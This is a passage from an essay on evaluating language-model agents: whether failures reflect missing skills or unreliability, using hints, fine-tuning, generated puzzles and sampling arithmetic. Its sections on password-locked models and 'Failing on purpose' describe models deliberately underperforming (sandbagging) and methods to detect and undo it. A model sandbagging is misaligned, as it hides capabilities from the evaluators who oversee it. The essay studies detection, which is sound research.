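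A generous hint can also supply the skill the environment is meant to test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) propose that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't provide the capability. In a test of translating French words, telling the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary isn't. The hint about the crate by the door is fair in a test of pushing crates to their targets, but not in a test of noticing blocked routes.

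### An easier problem as a hint

*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help on 98 maths problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had failed in all eight attempts. It included only problems where every attempt had ended before the token limit. This restriction matters because, on a larger set of problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share with no successful attempt from 33.1% to 10.6%.

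For each problem, the researchers obtained a correct solution from one of five stronger models and identified the essential steps. They then generated an easier problem that used some of those steps, and showed gpt-oss-120b the worked solution to the easier problem before the model tried the original again. Another language model checked that the example didn't give away the original solution.

With this help, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average success rate rose from 0% to 46.9%. Luck explains only a small part of this improvement. When the researchers reran the model on about 1,250 problems with no success in eight attempts, it solved 9.5% of them, equivalent to about nine out of 98.

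Lu and colleagues see these problems as revealing capabilities the model lacks. For most of the 78, though, the model could evidently use the necessary steps after seeing one example, so it may already have been able to carry them out but failed to select them. A comparison with an unrelated worked example would help to confirm this. The other 20 problems may require a skill the model lacks, or the example may have illustrated the wrong step, since the researchers tried only one example per problem.

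### Giving the agent the rules

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has four environments where agents have to discover hidden rules by acting, each with a different kind of rule. In Turn On Lights, the agent must switch on every light, but a light responds only if certain others are on or off. In Energy Dispatch, it runs a power grid for 120 days while wind and solar output follows hidden cycles. The researchers ran both environments again with the rules in the instructions.

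| Model | Lights, rules hidden | Lights, rules given | Energy, rules hidden | Energy, rules given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44% | 100% | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 100% | 23% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 100% | 11% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In Turn On Lights, the top three models applied the rules perfectly when given them but often couldn't discover them. The Llama models mostly failed even with the rules, so they also had trouble applying them. The same failure can therefore have different causes in different models.

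In Energy Dispatch, no model succeeded more than 20% of the time even when given the rules, so the hidden cycles can't be the only obstacle. The agent also has to meet demand every day within a budget while keeping emissions low and the grid stable. Two of the models did worse when given the rules, but with only 30 tasks this could be chance.

### Making one part of a task harder

Researchers can also start with a task that an agent can do and make one part of it harder. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested agents on 519 tasks using copies of popular websites, once with the normal site and once with a change. For example, the site might report that it had saved something when it hadn't. Each change has a label for the main skill an agent needs to recover from it, such as verification (checking the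 result) or backtracking (returning to an earlier point and trying something else).

The changes lowered the success rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. People's success rate fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt at a subset of 140 tasks. The agents' rates fell by an average of about 33 points when the changes called for backtracking or verification, but only 7 when they called for exploration. The exploration tasks were already the hardest on the normal sites, so their success rates had less room to fall.

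The agents also failed between 40% and 68% of the changed tasks that each had solved on the normal site, but the changes didn't cause all of these failures. Each agent ran each version only once, and an agent with a 60% chance of solving any task would fail about 40% of the tasks it had solved if it ran them again unchanged.

Other benchmarks break tasks into parts from the start. *Back to Basics* (2026) has 65 artificial websites built around 37 basic interactions, and grades each interaction in a task separately. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of simulated physical environments, provides an agent with interchangeable parts for perception, memory and planning, so researchers can replace one and see whether the failure disappears.

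### What transcripts can suggest

Researchers often read transcripts to look for a missing skill. Xu and colleagues labelled 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, giving some attempts more than one label. They found poor exploration in 38, memory faults in 27, repetition of useless actions in 13 and poor planning in only two. In one typical exploration error, a light works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. The agent switches on light 2, finds that the dependent light now works, and wrongly concludes that light 1 doesn't matter.

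These labels describe what the agent did, but not necessarily why. The harness kept the record of past actions and results but deleted the model's earlier reasoning, the same practice that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Without that reasoning, a model may look forgetful or explore badly, even if it would do neither in another harness. The rarity of planning errors is also hard to reconcile with Energy Dispatch, where the model usually failed even when given the rules.

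Xu and colleagues tested the memory explanation in Repo System, an environment where the agent has to install compatible versions of software packages. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded 65.8% of the time when it could see the last 200 turns, 70.0% with 150, 76.7% with 100 and 70.8% with 50. This suggests that a long history hurts the model's performance, but the evidence is weak. Tasks in this environment end after 120 steps, so if a turn is one step, the agent sees its full history with either 150 or 200 turns, and the 4-point difference is chance. Adding a worked example raised the success rate by less than one point.

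Labelling failures with a program is more consistent, but the labels depend on the program's rules. For example, the program used by Yin and colleagues labels an attempt a "retry loop" if the agent repeats an action at least five times in a row. In 75% of the classified failures by the six main agents, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. The category for attempts with at least three failed actions was empty because every such attempt had already matched an earlier rule. The program couldn't classify 432 of the 3,469 failures.

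Even the skill labels that Yin and colleagues gave their own changes don't always match the failure. They expected backtracking to be the difficulty in a task about returning a purchase, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at verification when it received a false success message and stopped without checking the order.

Some signals predict failure very well without explaining it. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models on maths competition problems. When a model's reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than of confidence, its answer was always wrong. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations from before it began to reason predicted success with at least 96% accuracy. The researchers warn that these signals may partly reflect how hard the question is. The problems came from several competitions, so the classifier may have learned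 partly to recognise the harder ones.

### Testing an explanation from transcripts

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, used an experiment to test an explanation drawn from transcripts. Their agents had to find a value on a simulated computer network, complete a series of other steps and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 attempts, but it succeeded in five of the six in which it found the value. The other nine attempts failed before it had anything to remember, so most of the failures were not memory problems, although the overall result looked like one.

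The transcripts suggested that the agent kept trying the wrong type of connection. To test this, the researchers ran 92 versions of the task with a hint about which services used which type, and again with an irrelevant message of the same length. They excluded five pairs because of technical faults. In the other 87, the agent found the value 83 times with the hint and 57 with the irrelevant message. This is good evidence that the explanation was right for this model.

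That explanation was wrong for the next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which found the value in 90 of 91 attempts with the irrelevant message but in only 72 of 91 with the hint. It then completed the task in 36% of the attempts where it had found the value, compared with 98% for the older model. An explanation for one model's failures may not apply to its successor, even in the same environment.

### Fine-tuning as a test

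Another test is to fine-tune the model briefly on a few examples of the task. If it then succeeds, it probably had the skill already, because a few examples can't teach a model to program. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this reasoning on models whose skills they had deliberately hidden.

Researchers trained *password-locked models* to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. Anyone testing it without the password would conclude that it was bad at programming.

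The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one group of problems also unlocked performance on others.

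If the warehouse agent starts succeeding after one or two examples from other floors, its 64 failures were probably not due to a missing skill. If it succeeds only after thousands of examples, the training may have taught it the skill. Giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill would help distinguish these cases. If that model improves just as much, the training probably teaches the skill.

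A model may have a skill and still fail after fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as training examples and recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many answers they used. Reinforcement learning recovered most of it without good examples, but only if the model's initial answers were good enough. Both methods may therefore fail on tasks that no person can demonstrate and the model never gets right.

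Password-locked models are also artificial and may be unusually easy to unlock. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that performance in eleven such models stayed low until the researchers pushed one component of the model's internal activity past a threshold, which recovered nearly all the hidden performance. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each hid skills through a different component, so a method that recovers skills hidden in one way may fail when they are hidden in another.

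### Failing on purpose

A model that sandbags, meaning it fails on purpose, can leave the same record as one that lacks a skill. In the warehouse, a sandbagging model could ignore every hint in the table, and the researcher would conclude that even giving it the opening moves doesn't help.

Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that an earlier score missed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. Changing the prompt was unreliable, but training on a single correct example consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement after training shows that a model can now do more than its earlier score suggested, but not that it was deliberately underperforming.

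Disabling part of a model can give clearer evidence, because it is unlikely to teach the model anything. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) did this with attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. Disabling the heads with the largest changes in their connections recovered hidden performance and left the models' honest performance almost unchanged.

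Psychologists detect faked memory problems with multiple-choice tests, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied the idea to language models. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 questions right if each has four options. The chance of getting ten or fewer right by guessing is about one in 7,000, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead, which the test can miss. The test also can't help in environments like the warehouse, where an agent that knows nothing would score about zero.

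### Does reinforcement learning add new skills?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. During this training, the model attempts each problem several times, and an automatic check scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. A common method then subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success counts as 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure as −0.25, so training makes the successful answers more likely. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

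This suggests that training can only strengthen what the model sometimes does already, and Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence for that view. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, their models had a higher pass@k after training than before when k was small, but a lower one when k was large.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, its chance is 90% on seven of them and 0.05% on the other three. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, but its pass@100 falls from 99% to 71%. If an evaluator then sees no successes on the last three problems, training caused those failures, and the base model could still solve them.

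ProRL (also 2025) and later work report the opposite result, that trained models can solve problems the base model never solved. If so, a base model's failure on every attempt doesn't show that training can't teach it to solve the problem. But the base model may have had a tiny chance of success rather than none, in which case training only raised that chance.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sides with those who think training adds capabilities, but explains this through existing skills. If a problem takes M steps and the steps succeed independently, the chance of solving it is

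success probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M

If a model has a 30% chance of getting each step right, its chance of solving a five-step problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the chance on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Training on single-step problems, where the model often succeeds, can therefore enable it to solve longer problems that it previously failed too often to learn from.

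To test this, the researchers invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rules of calculation. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right predicted success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The training also made the models worse at some problems, including some single operations.

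The paper treats a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts, but a model with a 0.24% chance of solving it on each attempt would fail all 128 73% of the time. Whether the training created a capability therefore depends partly on the definition of capability. The model already had the capability if any chance of success above zero counts, but gained it through training if the success rate must exceed some threshold, as in Cover@τ.

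Long environments make this kind of failure more likely. Suppose the warehouse agent has a 2% chance of an irreversible mistake on each of 230 moves. It succeeds about 1% of the time and has a 54% chance of failing all 64 attempts. If training cuts the risk to 0.5% per move, the agent succeeds 32% of the time without learning anything new about crates.

Lu and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b on new problems built from the steps of problems it had failed. They tested it on the roughly 1,250 original problems it had failed in all eight attempts before training. In eight new attempts at each, the trained model solved 25.0% of them at least once, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. The trained model solved 14 problems in all eight attempts, while the untrained model solved none in all eight.

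Training clearly helped with problems that had no recorded success, but eight failures are consistent with a success probability as high as 31%. Running the untrained model thousands of times on those 14 problems would show whether it could already solve them occasionally.

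## Testing a class of problems with generated variants

Results from one warehouse floor can't show whether language models can plan. For example, a model that would do well on most other floors may fail on this one because of an odd corridor.

Researchers therefore write *generators*, programs that build new environments from a few settings. A warehouse generator might take the size of the floor, the number of crates and the number of extra crates that have no target square. The rules for pushing crates stay the same, so an evaluator can raise one setting at a time and see where the success rate falls. The generator can also run a solver on each floor and discard any that can't be solved. Because the floors are new, the model is unlikely to have seen their solutions in training.

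### More work under the same rule

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated tasks that people would find tedious but not difficult. In one, the model has to count how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph. The table gives the share of problems that each model solved at least once in five attempts, for shorter and longer paragraphs.

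| Words to count | Paragraph | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shorter | 100% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 6 | shorter | 100% | 95% | 75% | 45% |
| 1 | longer | 100% | 90% | 100% | 65% |
| 6 | longer | 95% | 35% | 30% | 5% |

DeepSeek-R1 could handle a longer list or a longer paragraph, but not both at once. o1 looks almost perfect at these lengths, but its accuracy fell below 40% for lists of three or more words when the paragraphs were over ten times as long. A fixed benchmark of short paragraphs would not have shown this drop.

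Other generators change the story but not the amount of work. In *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), models read about a penalty shootout and must identify the winner. In some versions, a miss scores a point, the lowest score wins, or the players shoot the net at the ball. The model still only has to count to five for each team. Without worked examples, two reasoning models answered every question correctly, while models without special reasoning training averaged about 90%. So the reasoning models could follow unfamiliar rules, at least ones this simple.

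Malek and colleagues also altered 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivially easy. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. The answer is no. The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

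The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, where they often repeated the reasoning from the famous version. They did better when the easy problem had a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams, so much of the trouble came from applying a memorised solution where it didn't fit. An evaluator who only made the puzzles bigger wouldn't have found this.

### Escape rooms and timetables

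*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates escape rooms for agents, made of tools and items. One tool might decode a number that another tool needs as its input, and the last tool produces the code that opens the exit. The agent sees only some of the tools and items at first and uncovers others as it goes.

The generator starts from the exit and works backwards, adding parts that supply the missing inputs until the room reaches the required size. It then runs all the tools to calculate the answer, and discards the room if this fails. At least one person solved each remaining room. The table shows how often people and the three best models escaped.

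| Parts in the room | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 15 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 81.7% | 71.0% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| 25 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 13.3% |

Agents often solved many parts of the rooms they failed to escape. In rooms with 20 parts, MiniMax-M2 escaped only 5% of the time but solved 43% of the parts on average. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents can handle single tools but struggle to carry results from one tool to the next in a chain.

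The setting described as dependency depth actually counts the parts in a room, and a room with 25 parts may contain several short chains instead of one long one. Bigger rooms also have more text to read and need more actions. The decline therefore shows that bigger rooms are harder, but not that depth is the reason.

*ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies the length of a task separately from how misleading it is. The agent gets a timetable with 35 cells and has to fill each blank cell from 25 candidates. The number of blanks controls the length. The *decoy budget* controls how misleading the task is, by setting the number of candidates that fit their own cell but break a rule for the whole timetable. For example, a course may cost less than the cell's limit of 460 but push the total cost over the timetable's limit of 10,895, whatever the agent chooses for the other blanks.

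With no decoys, agents took more steps as the number of blanks rose. With the number of blanks fixed at 15, three Qwen3.5 models scored lower as the decoy budget rose from 0 to 25. An agent that fails with many blanks and no decoys probably loses track during long tasks, while one that fails with few blanks and many decoys probably has trouble with the overall rules.

Each combination of settings has only six tasks, so it is uncertain exactly where a model starts to fail. The generator is also biased towards decoys that break an upper limit, such as total price. An agent might avoid many of them by always picking the cheapest candidate that fits, without planning the timetable.

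### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) started the best-known dispute about generated puzzles. It tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size could be adjusted.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's talent agent unless their own is there too. The other two puzzles are Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces swap sides, and Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

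The model had to write out a complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each one. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, most of them with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

Success rates were high on small puzzles and fell to about zero beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight discs. The models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size where they stopped succeeding, even though most were well below the token limit. Raising the limit would therefore probably not have helped.

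Shojaee and colleagues then added a solution algorithm to the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. From all their results, the researchers concluded that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises.

### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. Malek and colleagues report that it began as a joke but consider some of its criticisms legitimate.

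The strongest objection is that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible, so the models could only score zero on them. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three. This is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes, though their revised paper says only that the puzzle's dynamics change at that point. The removal doesn't affect their main result for River Crossing, because the models mostly failed from three pairs up, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

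Lawsen also argued that long answers didn't fit within the output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disc solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution 82,000, so his objection holds for 13 discs or more. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped those sizes too. But an eight-disc solution takes about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain why models failed at that size.

A related objection is that the models could have continued but stopped early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early might also explain why models used fewer tokens on the largest puzzles. It doesn't explain illegal moves, though. With ten discs, the first illegal move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves.

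Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. The programs are good evidence that the models know how to solve the puzzle, but not that they can write out 32,767 correct moves.

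The experiment with the supplied algorithm provides weaker evidence than it appears to. The models could probably already produce the well-known recursive method for Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it added little. For Checker Jumping, the supplied algorithm was a search that tries every legal move and backs up when it gets stuck. A model that followed it would still have had to search, so the prompt hadn't reduced the task to carrying out a list of steps.

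### A collapse without any loss of skill

Neither side needs an output limit or a missing skill to explain most of the Tower of Hanoi results. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, however many discs there are, and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then

success probability = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Discs | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
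| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.9% accuracy per move, success falls from 60% with nine discs to 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 1.7% with twelve. On a chart this looks like a sudden loss of ability, but the model's accuracy per move hasn't changed. Even cutting the error rate to a tenth would let the model handle only three or four more discs.

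DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would solve the nine-disc puzzle about 3% of the time, so it would usually succeed at most once in 25 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed at nine discs, as this calculation predicts.

The researchers also tested whether random sampling causes the mistakes by rerunning DeepSeek-R1 with its temperature set to zero. It failed with one fewer disc than before. This suggests that random sampling wasn't the main problem, but a model can still make mistakes without randomness, and those mistakes add up over a long solution.

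Some results don't fit a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. If that rate were the same in both puzzles, the first mistake should usually come at about the same place. The model may have been less accurate with more discs, or the difference may be due to chance, since there were few attempts.

Accumulated mistakes explain the River Crossing results even less well. A model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 moves 90% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake at about move 4. Each move also requires much more thought than in Tower of Hanoi, because the player has to work out who can safely travel together and who can stay behind. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the larger puzzles in training. Of the four puzzles, River Crossing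 provides the best evidence that those models lacked a skill.

The same calculation distinguishes between models in *AgentEscapeBench*. Claude Opus 4.6 escaped 90% of the rooms with five parts, so at a constant success rate per part it should escape 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the rooms with 25, and it escaped 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview should have escaped about 65% of those rooms but escaped only 13%, far too few to be explained by chance. Gemini either got worse at something in large rooms, such as remembering earlier clues, or ran into the limit on steps.

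An evaluator can check whether the error rate per step is constant by plotting the logarithm of the success rate against the number of steps. If it is constant, the points lie on a straight line. If the points bend downwards, the steps are getting harder for the agent.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the puzzle tests with mostly newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They used nine puzzles, such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and graph colouring, and accepted an answer only if it obeyed every rule. Models again did well on small puzzles, but their performance dropped sharply as the puzzles got larger, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and getting better at one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

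Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, so they read a sudden drop as a sign of shortcuts. But they also give the formula above for Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. They define the threshold as the size at which success falls fastest, so any declining curve has one. Their results show that newer models also fail on large puzzles, but the sharpness of the drop doesn't show why they fail.

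### A million moves without an error

If small mistakes cause the collapse, catching them should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson and colleagues, tested this on Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, and their system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

It asked a model for only one move at a time. For each move, it collected answers from separate calls to a language model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then made that move. Before counting the votes, it threw out any answer that showed signs of being unreliable.

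An invented example shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time and the wrong answers always agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the vote picks the wrong move is then

1 / (1 + 99^k)

With k = 4, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million per move, and the chance of at least one wrong move over the whole puzzle is about 1%. The system needs only about four answers per move. A single model with 99% accuracy and no voting would have practically no chance of finishing.

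Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model made the same mistake every time it was given a certain position, more votes would not correct it. The million correct moves are therefore evidence that the model's errors on single moves were mostly occasional, so that correct answers could outnumber them.

The system relied heavily on its harness. Meyerson and colleagues decided how to divide the task, and the software kept the game going from one call to the next, so no model had to keep track of a thousand earlier moves. Tower of Hanoi also suits this method unusually well because a simple rule determines each move. The player alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move with another disc, so an agent that knows the rule doesn't have to plan ahead.

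River Crossing would be a harder test, because a legal move can still lead to a dead end, and voting on one move at a time might not detect it. The million-move result shows that models can complete a long solution if someone can divide it into easy steps. It doesn't show that the models could have found those steps themselves, or that one model could write out the whole solution in a single answer.

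### Simple questions and a missing skill

Generated variants can also show how reliable a model is on tasks that need only a step or two. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no tools, so an unsuitable agent harness can't explain their mistakes.

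The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, these five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable when a score requires several correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time.

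All five models succeeded in every family when given four tries, so they don't persistently fail any family in the exam, and their mistakes are evidence of unreliability. Weaker models were much less consistent. For one of the 18, the rate of succeeding at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding every time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved results far less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. This is what we would expect if a model misreads the picture at the start, since more reasoning doesn't correct a wrong count of mugs. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, similarly attributes 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and only 1% to reasoning alone.

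The 73% is still hard to interpret without knowing how many of the questions used pictures. If 70% of them did, visual questions would be only slightly harder than the rest. The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions could also have raised the figure. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, which favours whatever those models found difficult. *HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids this by checking that people can solve its 2,876 visual questions, regardless of how models perform on them. It also found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

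Some visual tests come closer to persistent failure. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people answered 96.1% of 85 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 10.6%. It scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task, which include counting separate regions and following paths. But each kind had only five questions, so a model with a 25% chance of getting each one right would score zero on a given kind 24% of the time. *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) tested the models of that time on images with hidden text and colour-blindness charts, which people read at a glance, and found that more attempts didn't help.

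Together, these studies make it likely that many models have a weakness in perception, not just bad luck on a few questions. But perception covers many skills, and *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't show that the best models lack any particular one. A researcher could narrow down the cause by replacing the picture of the mugs with an accurate written description. If the model then answers correctly every time, its difficulty is in reading the picture.

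A generator could then vary the number of mugs. A model that gets each mug right 99% of the time would get a picture with four mugs right 96% of the time and one with 30 mugs right 74% of the time, even though its accuracy per mug is the same. If it kept failing with two large mugs set well apart, a small error rate per mug couldn't explain the failures, and a missing skill would be much more likely.

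## What "cannot at any budget" would have to mean

Even when a model fails on every large version of a generated puzzle, the claim that it couldn't solve them at any budget is usually false if taken literally.

### Why unlimited attempts usually succeed

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score s, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

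probability of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_V))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. Because exp(s) is always above zero, every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite answer, including the correct one, also has some chance. If p is above zero, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

The chance can be extremely small, though. If the warehouse agent picks one of four directions at random for each of 230 moves, it produces a particular solution about once in 10¹³⁸ attempts. We can't infer anything about its skill from the fact that it would eventually succeed.

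In practice, p is often much larger than a record of no successes suggests. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed in all 128 samples. Another 128 samples from the same model solved about 19.5% of them.

### When p really is zero, or attempts don't help

The argument assumes that any token can come next, but software often drops the unlikely ones before choosing. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes the two usual methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold. If the model gives "left" a probability of 96% and the threshold is 95%, "left" is the only option, and the model cannot produce a solution that needs "up" at that point. Different reasoning beforehand might change those percentages, so the model may still reach a solution another way.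 According to *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), it is very difficult to work out which sequences such methods exclude.

A solution may also be too long for the model's output limit, as with 13 discs in Tower of Hanoi. More attempts don't help in that case, but a harness that prompts the model for one move at a time does.

Irreversible actions matter when the environment doesn't reset. An agent with a 1% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts if the warehouse were reset before each one. In a real warehouse with one set of crates, its chance stays at 1% whatever the budget.

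Finally, someone has to recognise the successful attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof, with unit tests and AI judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts and the tests wrongly accept 1% of its failures. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are then correct, and further sampling doesn't change that share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that adding AI judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

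### Comparison with blind search

A more useful claim is that success costs the agent at least as much as blind search, and that the cost rises just as fast as the puzzles grow. If there are N possible sequences of actions and S of them succeed, random guessing takes N/S attempts on average. An agent with success probability p takes 1/p. Its advantage is therefore

advantage over blind search = (N/S) / (1/p) = pN/S

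In an invented family of puzzles, a robot must cross n rooms. Each room has four doors and a sign with a clue to the right one. The robot finds out only at the end of the attempt whether it chose correctly. Agent A picks the right door half the time. Agent B always gets the first three rooms right, perhaps because it has memorised them, and guesses in the others. The table shows the average number of attempts per success.

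| Rooms | Blind search (4ⁿ) | Agent A (2ⁿ) | Agent B (4ⁿ⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 | 17 billion |

Agent B does better with five rooms, but it stays 64 times as likely to succeed as blind search however many rooms there are. Agent A's advantage over blind search doubles with every room, so it must be getting something from the signs. Both agents would almost certainly fail all 64 attempts at a 20-room puzzle, so an evaluator has to compare them on puzzles small enough that they sometimes succeed. In 10,000 attempts at each size, A's successes would fall from about 310 with five rooms to 80 with seven, and B's from about 625 to 40.

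A steep rise in the budget an agent needs doesn't by itself show that the agent lacks a skill, because a constant error rate per step is enough to cause one, as in Tower of Hanoi. The evaluator has to check whether the budget rises as fast as it would for blind search.

Blind search must also get the same feedback as the agent. If the robot learned at once that a door was wrong and could pick another, trying doors in turn would take 2.5 tries per room on average, or 50 for 20 rooms. An agent that needed a million attempts would then be far worse than blind search.

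### Counting the length of attempts

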